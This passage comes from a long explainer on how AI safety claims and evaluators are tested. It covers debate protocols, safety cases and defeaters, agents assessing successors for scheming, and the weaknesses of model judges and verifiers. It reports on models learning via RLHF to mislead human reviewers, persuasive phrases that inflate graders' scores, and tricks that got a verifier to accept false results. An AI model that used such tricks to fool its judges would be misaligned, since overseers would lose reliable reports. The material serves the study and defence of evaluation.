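Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that the main claim is false and still give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, say that 99% is too low, and earn 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. An honest prover earns much more against an unreasonable estimator, for example 0.8 if the estimator gives a true subclaim a 20% chance. The prover therefore has to show where the estimator is wrong, and earns very little from an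 argument too complicated for either side to assess.

The guarantee for honest provers has two main conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion:

Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any single subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it:

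| Papers said to support the claim | Papers that must be wrong to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | About 4 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

If each paper has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority of 66 is overturned at most about 20% of the time. With 50 papers, the formula gives no useful limit. A mathematical proof with 50 essential steps is just as sensitive, because one bad step ruins it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it would reject many sound proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

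The proof constructs a good estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. This shows that such an estimator exists and how large it might have to be, but not that training would produce one. The limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The protocol also gives the right incentives only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the person's final verdict is right. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the researchers published a correction in July 2026.

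*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages and the need to estimate probabilities. In its protocol, the opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim to pursue. If the prover says that 66 of the 99 papers support a false claim, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so an opponent picking at random finds a bad one about one time in four. Over five rounds with the same sensitivity, the opponent would reach a false statement in about one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. Checking every branch would mean looking at 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) statements.

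Honesty is then the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. But the protocol covers the same class of problems as before, and the prover still loses if every argument it can find is sensitive. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns only a verdict. Neither paper tests its protocol on language models, so nobody knows how often the arguments people need to check in practice are stable enough for these protocols to work.

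## Challenging the argument that an AI system is safe

People can find out whether most software works by using it, but releasing an AI system to find out whether it is dangerous could cause harm, so the developer has to argue in advance that the system is safe. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Regulators often require safety cases for machines that could injure people, and AI developers and regulators are now considering them for the most capable models.

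### From a thousand refusals to a safe release

Suppose a company wants to show that its new chatbot won't help people make poisons. A very small safety case might have these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the chatbot won't help people make poisons |
| Sub-claim | The chatbot refuses requests for help with poisons |
| Sub-claim | Outsiders can't remove the training that makes it refuse |
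| Evidence for the sub-claim about refusals | The chatbot refused all 1,000 requests in a test |
| Inference from that evidence | A chatbot that refuses requests in a test also refuses them in use |

Safety cases for real models have the same structure with many more levels. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template for arguing that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this claim into two sub-claims, that the model wouldn't make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

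The chatbot company's evidence may be perfectly sound. The testers sent 1,000 requests, the chatbot refused them all, and nobody miscounted. If the requests were a random sample of those that users will send, the company could be 95% confident that the chatbot answers no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.3%, of them. (In a million requests, that would still allow about 3,000 answers.)

But the testers wrote the requests themselves, perhaps as single, direct questions. A user might spread the question over ten messages, pose as a toxicologist or write in Welsh. The test included no such requests, so it is little evidence of how the chatbot would respond to them, and the chatbot could refuse every test request and still help someone make a poison.

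Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a method for exposing weak inferences of this kind. The people making the case must explain in ordinary language why the system has the property they claim, and each claim should have to be true if everything below it is true. To meet that standard, the chatbot company would have to add a side claim, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as an assumption or justification that supports the inference. Here it might be "the 1,000 requests cover the ways in which people will ask". Writing that down makes it obvious that nothing in the safety case supports it.

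### Stating a doubt and settling it

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

| Defeater | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A user has already got the chatbot to explain how to make a poison |
| Undermining | The evidence | The scoring software counted any reply that began "I can't help" as a refusal, even if instructions followed |
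| Undercutting | The inference | The test used single messages, but users can build up to a request over several |

Safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but often without recording the doubts, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues point out in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Assurance 2.0 makes the doubts explicit and gives people a procedure for dealing with them:

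1. State the doubt and attach it to the claim, evidence or inference that it challenges.
2. Treat every claim above that point as unsupported.
3. Gather evidence about the doubt. The reply may become a small safety case of its own, which people can challenge in turn.
4. If the evidence refutes the doubt, record why and restore the claims above it. If the evidence sustains the doubt, change the system or the argument and check again.

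For the chatbot, an engineer might write that the test did not cover requests that build up over several messages. The record of 1,000 refusals is still accurate, but it no longer supports the sub-claim about refusals or the top claim. Testers then hold 500 conversations that build up to a request, and the chatbot gives instructions in 20 of them. This sustains the defeater, so the company retrains the chatbot.

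If the retrained chatbot refuses in all 500 fresh conversations, the company has refuted the doubt for conversations like these. The 95% upper limit on the share in which the chatbot would comply is 0.6%. The company still has no evidence about conversations in Welsh, which need a separate defeater. If the company can't fully settle a doubt, it has to record what remains and weigh it before release.

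Any open doubt suspends the top claim, so a frivolous one can waste a lot of time. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking these doubts, called defeaters, by how much they would reduce confidence, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely the evidence is to sustain them and how much work they would take to resolve.

The people who built a system are usually trying to show that it is safe, which makes it hard for them to find its defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team search first, then colleagues who had no part in the safety case, and then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the opposite biases of the defence and prosecution largely cancel out. That is a little optimistic, since both sides can share an assumption, but outsiders do sometimes find serious flaws. External reviewers of one missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental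 launch, and a participant partly credited their lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### How small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how sure a developer would need to be of each part of a safety case. They took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which must be true, and set a target of 95% confidence in the whole. If *p* is the confidence in each component, two methods give almost the same answer:

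Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 99.3%

Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 99.3%

Multiplying the confidence in each component gives the overall confidence only if the components are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit whether or not they are. With only 95% confidence in each of the seven components, the product would be 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence on questions about the future, such as what attackers will be able to do, and a whole safety case has far more than seven components.

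They then tried using a language model to supply some of the probabilities. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each of eight defeaters of the cyber case was to be sustained. The copies then received a summary of one another's answers and made new estimates, for up to five rounds. The estimates for seven defeaters were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around the extra training testers use to bring out its abilities, was 19%.

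The standard deviation of each estimate over ten runs was only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. But copies of one model would tend to give similar estimates even if those estimates were wrong, because they have the same biases. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the method's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. The researchers chose those questions themselves, though, and forecasting public events well doesn't show that the method is reliable for assessing defeaters.

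### Lists and records of defeaters

A checklist may help people think of doubts they would otherwise miss. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with defeaters and added arguments from their own work on drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers labelled the defeaters separately, then settled on seven categories. For each category, the table gives one of their drone examples and an example for the chatbot.

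| Category | Drone | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights supposedly show that the battery will last for eight minutes | A thousand refusals supposedly show that it refuses everything |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery | People use it in a language that nobody tested |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests left out turbulence | The scoring software miscounts refusals |
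| Requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the radio link | The list of dangerous subjects leaves one out |
| Structure | There is no backup transmitter | There is no second safeguard if a refusal fails |
| Adversary | Somebody jams the signal | Somebody hunts for wording that gets an answer |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector | Somebody misuses it in a way that nobody imagined |

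Some of the fallacies make an argument look more rigorous than it is. One is pseudo-precision, as in the argument that a drone is safe to fly because the forecast gusts of 17.9 metres per second are below its limit of 18. A forecast is unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a metre per second.

Six safety arguments are a small sample, and the categories overlap. Gohar and colleagues applied the list to a new drone system but didn't test the list with users, so we don't know whether it helps people find more defeaters. They also warn that a fixed list may discourage people from looking for doubts outside its categories.

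The group later studied how people record defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for a good record. They arranged the criteria into a card that covers who raised the doubt, what it challenges, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the developers have responded.

Gohar and colleagues tried the card on a drone and on a program made of DNA. The drone combines several sensors to avoid collisions, but when they disagree it can switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The developers address this by keeping the camera from pointing near the sun. The card also lists radar clutter as a cause of disagreement, so a reader can see that the remedy covers only some cases. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards but haven't yet studied how other people use them.

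They warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a safety case look more thoroughly tested than it is. The chatbot company could list 50 doubts such as "unless the test server lost power", refute them all and report a perfect record, while leaving out the doubt about requests that build up over several messages. That record would be as uninformative as a perfect mutation score on faults that any test would catch. The group uses the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, mislabelling or selectively including defeaters in this way.

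A card must include the reason the doubt matters and how serious it is, which should make trivial doubts easier to spot. But a doubt that nobody wrote down won't appear on any card, and Gohar and colleagues accept that defeater hacking remains possible. They suggest assessment by outsiders as one remedy.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its earlier level or only restore it, and the warning also bears on this question. Raising it seems reasonable after 500 new conversations with the chatbot, because the company has learned something. But if every refutation raised confidence, a company could become as confident as it liked by inventing doubts that are easy to refute.

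### Grading defeaters automatically

Language models can write defeaters faster than people can judge them, so Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) tried to automate the judging in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. They used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 wrote for an earlier study by Viger and colleagues. Of these, 75 were about a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 were about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN.

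Two human reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it described the flaw, explained the reason for concern and identified the part of the safety case it challenged. Their agreement was poor, ranging from −0.02 to 0.44 depending on the safety case and the criterion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had marked the same way, then tested them on 92 defeaters, most of which the reviewers had marked differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 for their preferred classifier, but this score appears to count a mark as correct if it matches either reviewer's. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other gives a 2, the classifier's mark would then almost always be counted as correct. When compared with one reviewer at a time, the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

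The next table shows how often each gave the top mark and how well the classifier agreed with each reviewer on the same scale as before.

| What they marked | Top marks, reviewer 1 | Top marks, reviewer 2 | Top marks, classifier | Classifier's agreement with reviewers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, flaw | 23 of 42 | 27 of 42 | 36 of 42 | 0.34 and 0.34 |
| Cruise control, reason | 27 of 42 | 22 of 42 | 40 of 42 | −0.09 and 0.10 |
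| Collider, flaw | 23 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0.07 and −0.06 |
| Collider, reason | 29 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 46 of 50 | −0.06 and −0.03 |

The classifier gave the top mark 92% of the time, and in six of the eight comparisons its agreement with a reviewer was close to chance. An engineer who used it to filter out bad defeaters would keep nearly all of them.

Rohlinger and colleagues also say that automation improved agreement by about 40%, citing agreement between the two reviewers as low as −0.50 on the test defeaters. But they chose most of those defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, which explains the low starting point. The study is better evidence that experts disagree about what makes a good defeater than that software can resolve their disagreement.

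### When AI agents write the safety assessment

Agents may come to write much of the safety case as well as the challenges to it. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Each generation of agents helps estimate the chance that the next is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the next generation passes, it helps assess the one after it. An assessment can be convincing but wrong even if no agent intends to deceive, and such an error could allow a scheming system to help assess its successor.

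The argument starts from tasks that people judge badly. Some research tasks have a clear standard of success, such as proving a theorem. Others have no clear standard but are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The worrying tasks have no clear standard, and human judgement of them is systematically wrong.

One such task is deciding what a test result implies about behaviour in use. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on an honesty test, and judge how much these reveal. Concluding from 1,000 refusals that a system is safe to release is a small example. An agent that runs routine safety tests has to make similar judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results.

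Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, so their approval becomes weaker evidence that a report is correct. Suppose reviewers notice 80 of the 100 errors in a batch of reports. If training removed exactly those 80, the next batch would have 20 errors and the reviewers would notice none. The reports would be more accurate, but a clean review would no longer be evidence that a report was correct.

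Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. They give this as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. If agents start to invent the measures that later research tries to improve, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that relies on it.

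### Three studies with one assumption

An overall assessment can be badly overconfident even when every study behind it is reasonable, as with the ten papers that all depended on one assumption. Suppose three studies each conclude that a model is safe, and all of them assume that it behaves the same in tests as in use. If that assumption is wrong, the error affects all three studies. In most real cases, the studies' errors will be only partly shared.

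If *s* is the chance that this shared assumption is false, and *r* is the chance that a study is wrong for some reason of its own when the assumption is true:

Chance that one study is wrong = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Chance that all three are wrong = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*³

In every row of the table, each study has a 10% chance of being wrong. In the top row the errors are independent, and in the bottom row they all come from the shared assumption.

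| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance that all three studies are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

Even a 1% chance that the shared assumption is false makes it about eleven times as likely that all three studies are wrong. More studies that rely on the same assumption wouldn't help, because the chance that they are all wrong can never fall below the chance that the assumption is false.

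Correlation matters so much here because the studies are supposed to back one another up, which they can't do when they fail together. In the cyber fragment, where all seven components must be true, correlation makes the argument more likely to hold, because failures that occur together leave more cases in which nothing fails. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach, but this would work only to the extent that the arguments don't share assumptions.

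The agents' shared weights and training data are only one source of correlation. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers share biases and that studies often use the same methods. Some of these correlations are easy to see, but comparing studies two at a time can miss a dependence that involves three or more.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by having an agent choose a few decisive studies, but the result would then depend on the agent's judgement of which studies matter. Safety engineers can also use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another, and these may help with the dependencies that people know about.

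### Objections and replies

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. Physicists eventually abandoned the idea because experiments and a better theory went against it. With an advanced AI system, such a correction could come too late.

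Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones. Besides the effects of training and shared weights, agents could produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding. Nobody has measured whether agents' errors are harder to find, and Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research.

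Another objection is that AI reviewers are improving too, and GPT-5.5 did catch most of the errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers. Bowkis and colleagues see better AI review as a possible solution, but one with unsolved problems. A reviewer that learns from human judgements may also learn people's blind spots. A developer could instead train the reviewer on something easier to mark, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also learns to judge whether a new test measures honesty. But checking whether it has learned this requires someone who can already judge such tests.

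Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods could help, but that experts would still disagree on some of the smaller questions these methods produce, and that no existing method satisfactorily combines uncertain answers that are correlated.

Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He writes that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a pretty good record of evaluating, although he thinks other parts may be especially difficult. In a 2026 post about automating alignment research, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, similarly chose problems with public benchmarks, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for attempts to get round a model's refusals.

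This seems a sensible place to start, and it shows that some alignment work has a usable measure of progress. But a benchmark is a substitute for behaviour in use, so a good HarmBench score leaves the same gap as the 1,000 refusals. Somebody has to judge whether other evidence fills it.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argues that in ordinary AI development revenue eventually shows whether a system is capable, but that only fallible human judgement can show whether it is aligned. The claim about alignment is too strong for today's systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that current models often give away their bad behaviour by stating their intentions or doing something obviously deceptive. They are concerned about later systems that do neither.

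Bowkis and colleagues report no experiments of their own but propose some that would test the argument. In one, a red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team would look for them with the help of other agents. Another would give non-experts questions that only experts can judge, and measure how close the non-experts come to the experts' answers with different kinds of AI help.

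## How evaluators themselves are tested and where they fail

Hiding errors in papers and counting how many a reviewer finds, as Bowkis and colleagues propose, measures only one of the two mistakes an evaluator can make. A reviewer that objected to every paper would find all the hidden errors. A fuller test also includes sound items, and looks at which of the evaluator's own checks do any work:

1. Collect items that experts have confirmed are sound.
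2. Make a broken copy of each with one planted error, and another copy with a harmless change, as Dycke and Gurevych did with papers.
3. Give the evaluator every version without labels. Record the false-acceptance rate for the broken copies and the false-alarm rate for the others.
4. Disable one of the evaluator's checks, run the test again, restore the check and move on to the next.

Suppose a program reviews papers by checking that each cited source exists, that the totals in each table add up, and that the abstract matches the results. If switching off the totals check changes no verdict on a test set, the set may contain no wrong totals, or the check may never have worked. Either way, a good score on that test is not evidence that the program catches wrong totals.

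### What a flag or a pass is worth

Even with both error rates, a user can't tell how far to trust a verdict without knowing how common flaws are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are flawed, and an evaluator catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flagged items, 80 are flawed, or 47%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms. Of the 830 that pass, 20 are flawed, or 2.4%. The same evaluator gives very different results when flaws are rarer or more common:

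| Flawed items in 1,000 | Share of flagged items that are flawed | Share of passed items that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 89% | 18% |

Discrimination is 0.7 in every row. Flags therefore look more reliable on a benchmark where half the items are flawed than they would in ordinary use. For example, the best detector in *BadScientist* was tested on equal numbers of real and invented papers. If only one paper in 20 were invented, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be right.

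### Trying again until something passes

These figures assume that each item gets one attempt. If a flawed item passes 20% of the time and attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts. Of the 100 flawed items in the example, about 67 would eventually pass, along with nearly all of the 900 sound ones. The share of accepted items that are flawed would rise from 2.4% to about 7%. Retrying also removes nearly all the false alarms, so people with sound work have good reason to want it.

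Attempts are rarely fully independent. An ordinary test suite returns the same result each time it runs on the same program. Resubmitting an unchanged program therefore achieves nothing, though rewriting it until it passes can still work.

Training a model against a fallible judge has a similar effect, because it makes the kinds of answer the judge approves more common. Suppose a judge approves right answers and convincing wrong ones but rejects obviously wrong ones, and training keeps only what the judge approves:

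| Questions | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Easy, after training | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Hard, before training | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Hard, after training | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The model gets more answers right in both cases, but the judge now accepts every wrong answer the model still gives. On the hard questions, two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

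Training can also favor a feature that looks harmless, such as length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that when models were trained on a reward learned from people's preferences, most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over models without this training.

### A test on people, and what was wrong with it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that stands in for human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

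| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote for it. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a person tried. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

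The question-answering results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward never saw the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how plausible an argument sounded. These unanswerable questions are an extreme version of the hard questions in the example.

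Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and made a few smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but restored the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human judging. The programming result still stands, although the original experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment can't establish how strong the effect is when the model and the judge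 have the information they need.

*RLHS* (2025) measured people's satisfaction with models in a marketplace task, before and after they learned the outcome. A model trained on immediate feedback received an average score of 3.74 at first, but a significantly lower one once people knew the outcome. A model trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account scored 3.71 in hindsight. This remedy suits shopping better than a safety assessment, where the outcome may come too late.

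### Surface features that sway a model judge

Models have largely replaced people as judges in training and benchmarking, and they have their own weaknesses. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics collections, and people checked the solutions. The team then added persuasive language, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution. Fourteen models marked the solutions from 0 to 5 with and without the additions.

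The most effective addition was a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. In the detailed results for four judges, this raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem collection, by 3.55% on average. Appeals to authority raised it in 18, by 2.49% on average, and pleas about difficult circumstances raised it in only seven. These averages leave out the combinations where the score didn't rise, so they overstate the typical effect.

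Wrong solutions scored high even without persuasive language, which is arguably more worrying than the effect of persuasion. Qwen 2.5 14B gave them averages of 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 3.9 to 4.4, though some of the solutions may have deserved partial credit. Persuasive language raised the averages by a few tenths of a point at most.

Exaggerated claims may also raise a paper's score. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, added exaggerated sentences to one paper, and the average score GPT-4o gave it rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. This is very weak evidence because it comes from a single paper with five reviews of each version, though invented papers that claimed extraordinary improvements also did best in *BadScientist*.

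Length bias, once one of the best-known biases, seems to have faded in many judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges and found values below 0.011, roughly a tenth of those in studies from 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found more variation. When one answer was a padded version of the other, three judges preferred the padded one, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The two studies use different measures, so their numbers aren't comparable, but together they are a good reason to test the judge one plans to use.

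*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that model judges from 2026 hardly react to the order of the answers and penalise padding, but react to emotional tone and claims of authority as much as older judges did. Some changes of tone altered almost every judge's verdict and others affected almost no judge, so a panel of different models would often be swayed together. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned before answering were more robust to every bias tested.

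The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate, because a confident answer may also be longer or more detailed. The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore controls for length when it tests other biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harsher 500-sample test, in which the wrong answers use phrases like "It is definitively established that" and the correct ones are hedged. A judge that fails this test could be rewarding confidence, penalising doubt or both.

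*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which judges penalised expressions of uncertainty. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models received objections to their own answers. They changed their answers more often when the objection included more reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct. The most persuasive wording, which the study calls a "Sure Rebuttal", had one of the lowest rates of correcting a mistake, at 17.1%.

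A judge that gathers its own evidence can still be misled. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, an agent moved a database to a new system. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but a false note attributed to an expert led it to reduce its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and wrongly fail the work.

When models review papers, they tend to err towards false acceptance. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models gave at least 3 to papers that people gave an average of 2.5 or less, while scores were less inflated for papers that people rated 7 or higher. As with Gemini 3 Pro's marks for bad proofs, part of this is due to the scale, because low scores have more room to rise than high ones.

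### Disabling a verifier's checks

Tone doesn't affect an evaluator written as ordinary code, but its checks can still fail to work. In August 2026, Hill reported a test of a program he had written to verify evidence bundles. A bundle contains the files from an AI evaluation and a list of headline results. The program recalculates the results from the files and should reject the bundle if anything doesn't match.

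An outside engineer had already got the program to accept a false result by supplying an empty file, which left it nothing to compare. Hill adopted the engineer's fix and then found four more ways to get a false bundle accepted. In one, capitalising the severity labels on failed cases made the program give those cases no weight, so a vulnerability score of 0.45 became 0.

He then disabled the program's 112 refusal checks one at a time. They covered problems such as totals that disagreed with the underlying data, unreadable files and mismatched version stamps. After each change, he ran the program's 114 tests, then ran the program on one valid bundle and 16 bundles he had tampered with.

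| Stage | Disabled checks that the tests noticed |
|---|---|
| Original tests | 37 of 112 |
| After fixing the four holes and adding a tampered bundle for each | 39 of 119 |
| After adding a test for each check that had gone unnoticed | 112 of 119 |
| Later version | 143 of 143 |

The original tests missed 75 of the 112 disabled checks. The 16 tampered bundles, which were meant to show that the program could refuse something, caught only 10 by themselves. They could have caught at most 16, one per bundle, because disabling a check lets a bundle pass only if no other check refuses it.

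After the known holes were fixed, the number of original checks that made a test fail when disabled was still 37. Testing every check produced a perfect score, but Hill points out that this was largely guaranteed, since he wrote each new test to fail if its check was removed. The program still wasn't secure. The same outside engineer later got it to accept a bundle that linked to a file outside the bundle. No check covered such links, so disabling the existing checks couldn't reveal the problem.

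Hill's measuring tools failed too. One run reported a perfect 119 of 119, but only because two tests were already failing before he disabled anything, so every disabled check appeared to have been noticed. He lists seven failures in which a tool reported success without measuring what it should have. (The harness defect in Sion and April's experiment did the reverse, making valid tests fail.)

Hill wrote the verifier, the tests and the account of both, and all the bundles in the verifier's registry came from his own projects. Some of the 75 checks may have been redundant or impossible to trigger. The two-thirds figure comes from one program, so it gives little idea of how common the problem is elsewhere. Other developers could easily repeat the method on their own programs.

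Testers can plant defects in the material a language model judges, since the model has no separate refusal lines to delete. Delcourt and colleagues did this with software diagrams in a 2026 study that Hill describes, and the model judges caught 82.4% of the defects. Delcourt and colleagues warn that easy defects inflate such totals. A developer can also remove parts of a judge's instructions one at a time, much as Ma and colleagues did with the marking scheme and reference solution.

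### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A detection rate of 82.4% applies to planted defects. For code, Just and colleagues compared planted faults, called mutants, with natural ones. According to Hill's summary, 73% of the 357 real bugs they studied in five programs were coupled to common kinds of mutant, meaning roughly that tests which catch the mutants also tend to catch the bug. Another 17% were not coupled to any mutant. A test suite could therefore catch every mutant and still miss some real bugs.

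Wen and colleagues found a much larger gap with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, at detecting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the wrong programs that arose from Wen and colleagues' own training. The trigger may have given the earlier probe a signal that ordinary mistakes lack.

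Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, as Trojan-Bench's damaged proofs were for two Qwen models. So the detection rate on planted errors can be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones, depending on how the planted errors were chosen.

Suppose the evaluator from the first example catches 80% of planted errors, but only half of the natural errors resemble them, and it catches 30% of the rest:

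Detection rate = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

It would then pass 45 of the 100 flawed items instead of 20, and 5.3% of the items it passed would be flawed instead of 2.4%. A developer can't get the 50% or the 30% from the benchmark. They could estimate both from errors discovered later, but this would leave out the errors nobody has found. Reporting the detection rate for each kind of error would at least let users adjust the overall rate to the errors they expect.

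### Code and prose

The evidence is firmer for code than for prose because a program can settle more of the questions:

| Question | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Did the planted change make the item wrong? | Run both versions on the same input | Experts decide, and may disagree |
| Do planted errors resemble natural ones? | Compare them with recorded bugs and their fixes | Experts first have to find and label natural errors |
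| Can the wording affect the verdict? | Not if a test gives the verdict | Yes, if a person or model gives it |

Code loses some of this advantage when the expected values are wrong or when a model reads the program instead of running it. For prose, even the labels are uncertain. The researchers who checked Dycke and Gurevych's damaged papers, for example, agreed poorly with one another.

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem in economic theory under three procedures. In one, the model wrote a complete proof alone, under instructions that banned phrases such as "clearly" and required it to justify every step. In another, a second model tried to refute its claims and exposed three false ones. The last used a team of agents that had to flag every gap. The proof written alone looked the most finished but had been checked the least, while the team's work contained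 many warnings about what it hadn't proved. This was one problem run by one person, and Koren stresses that the mathematics in all three versions remains unverified.
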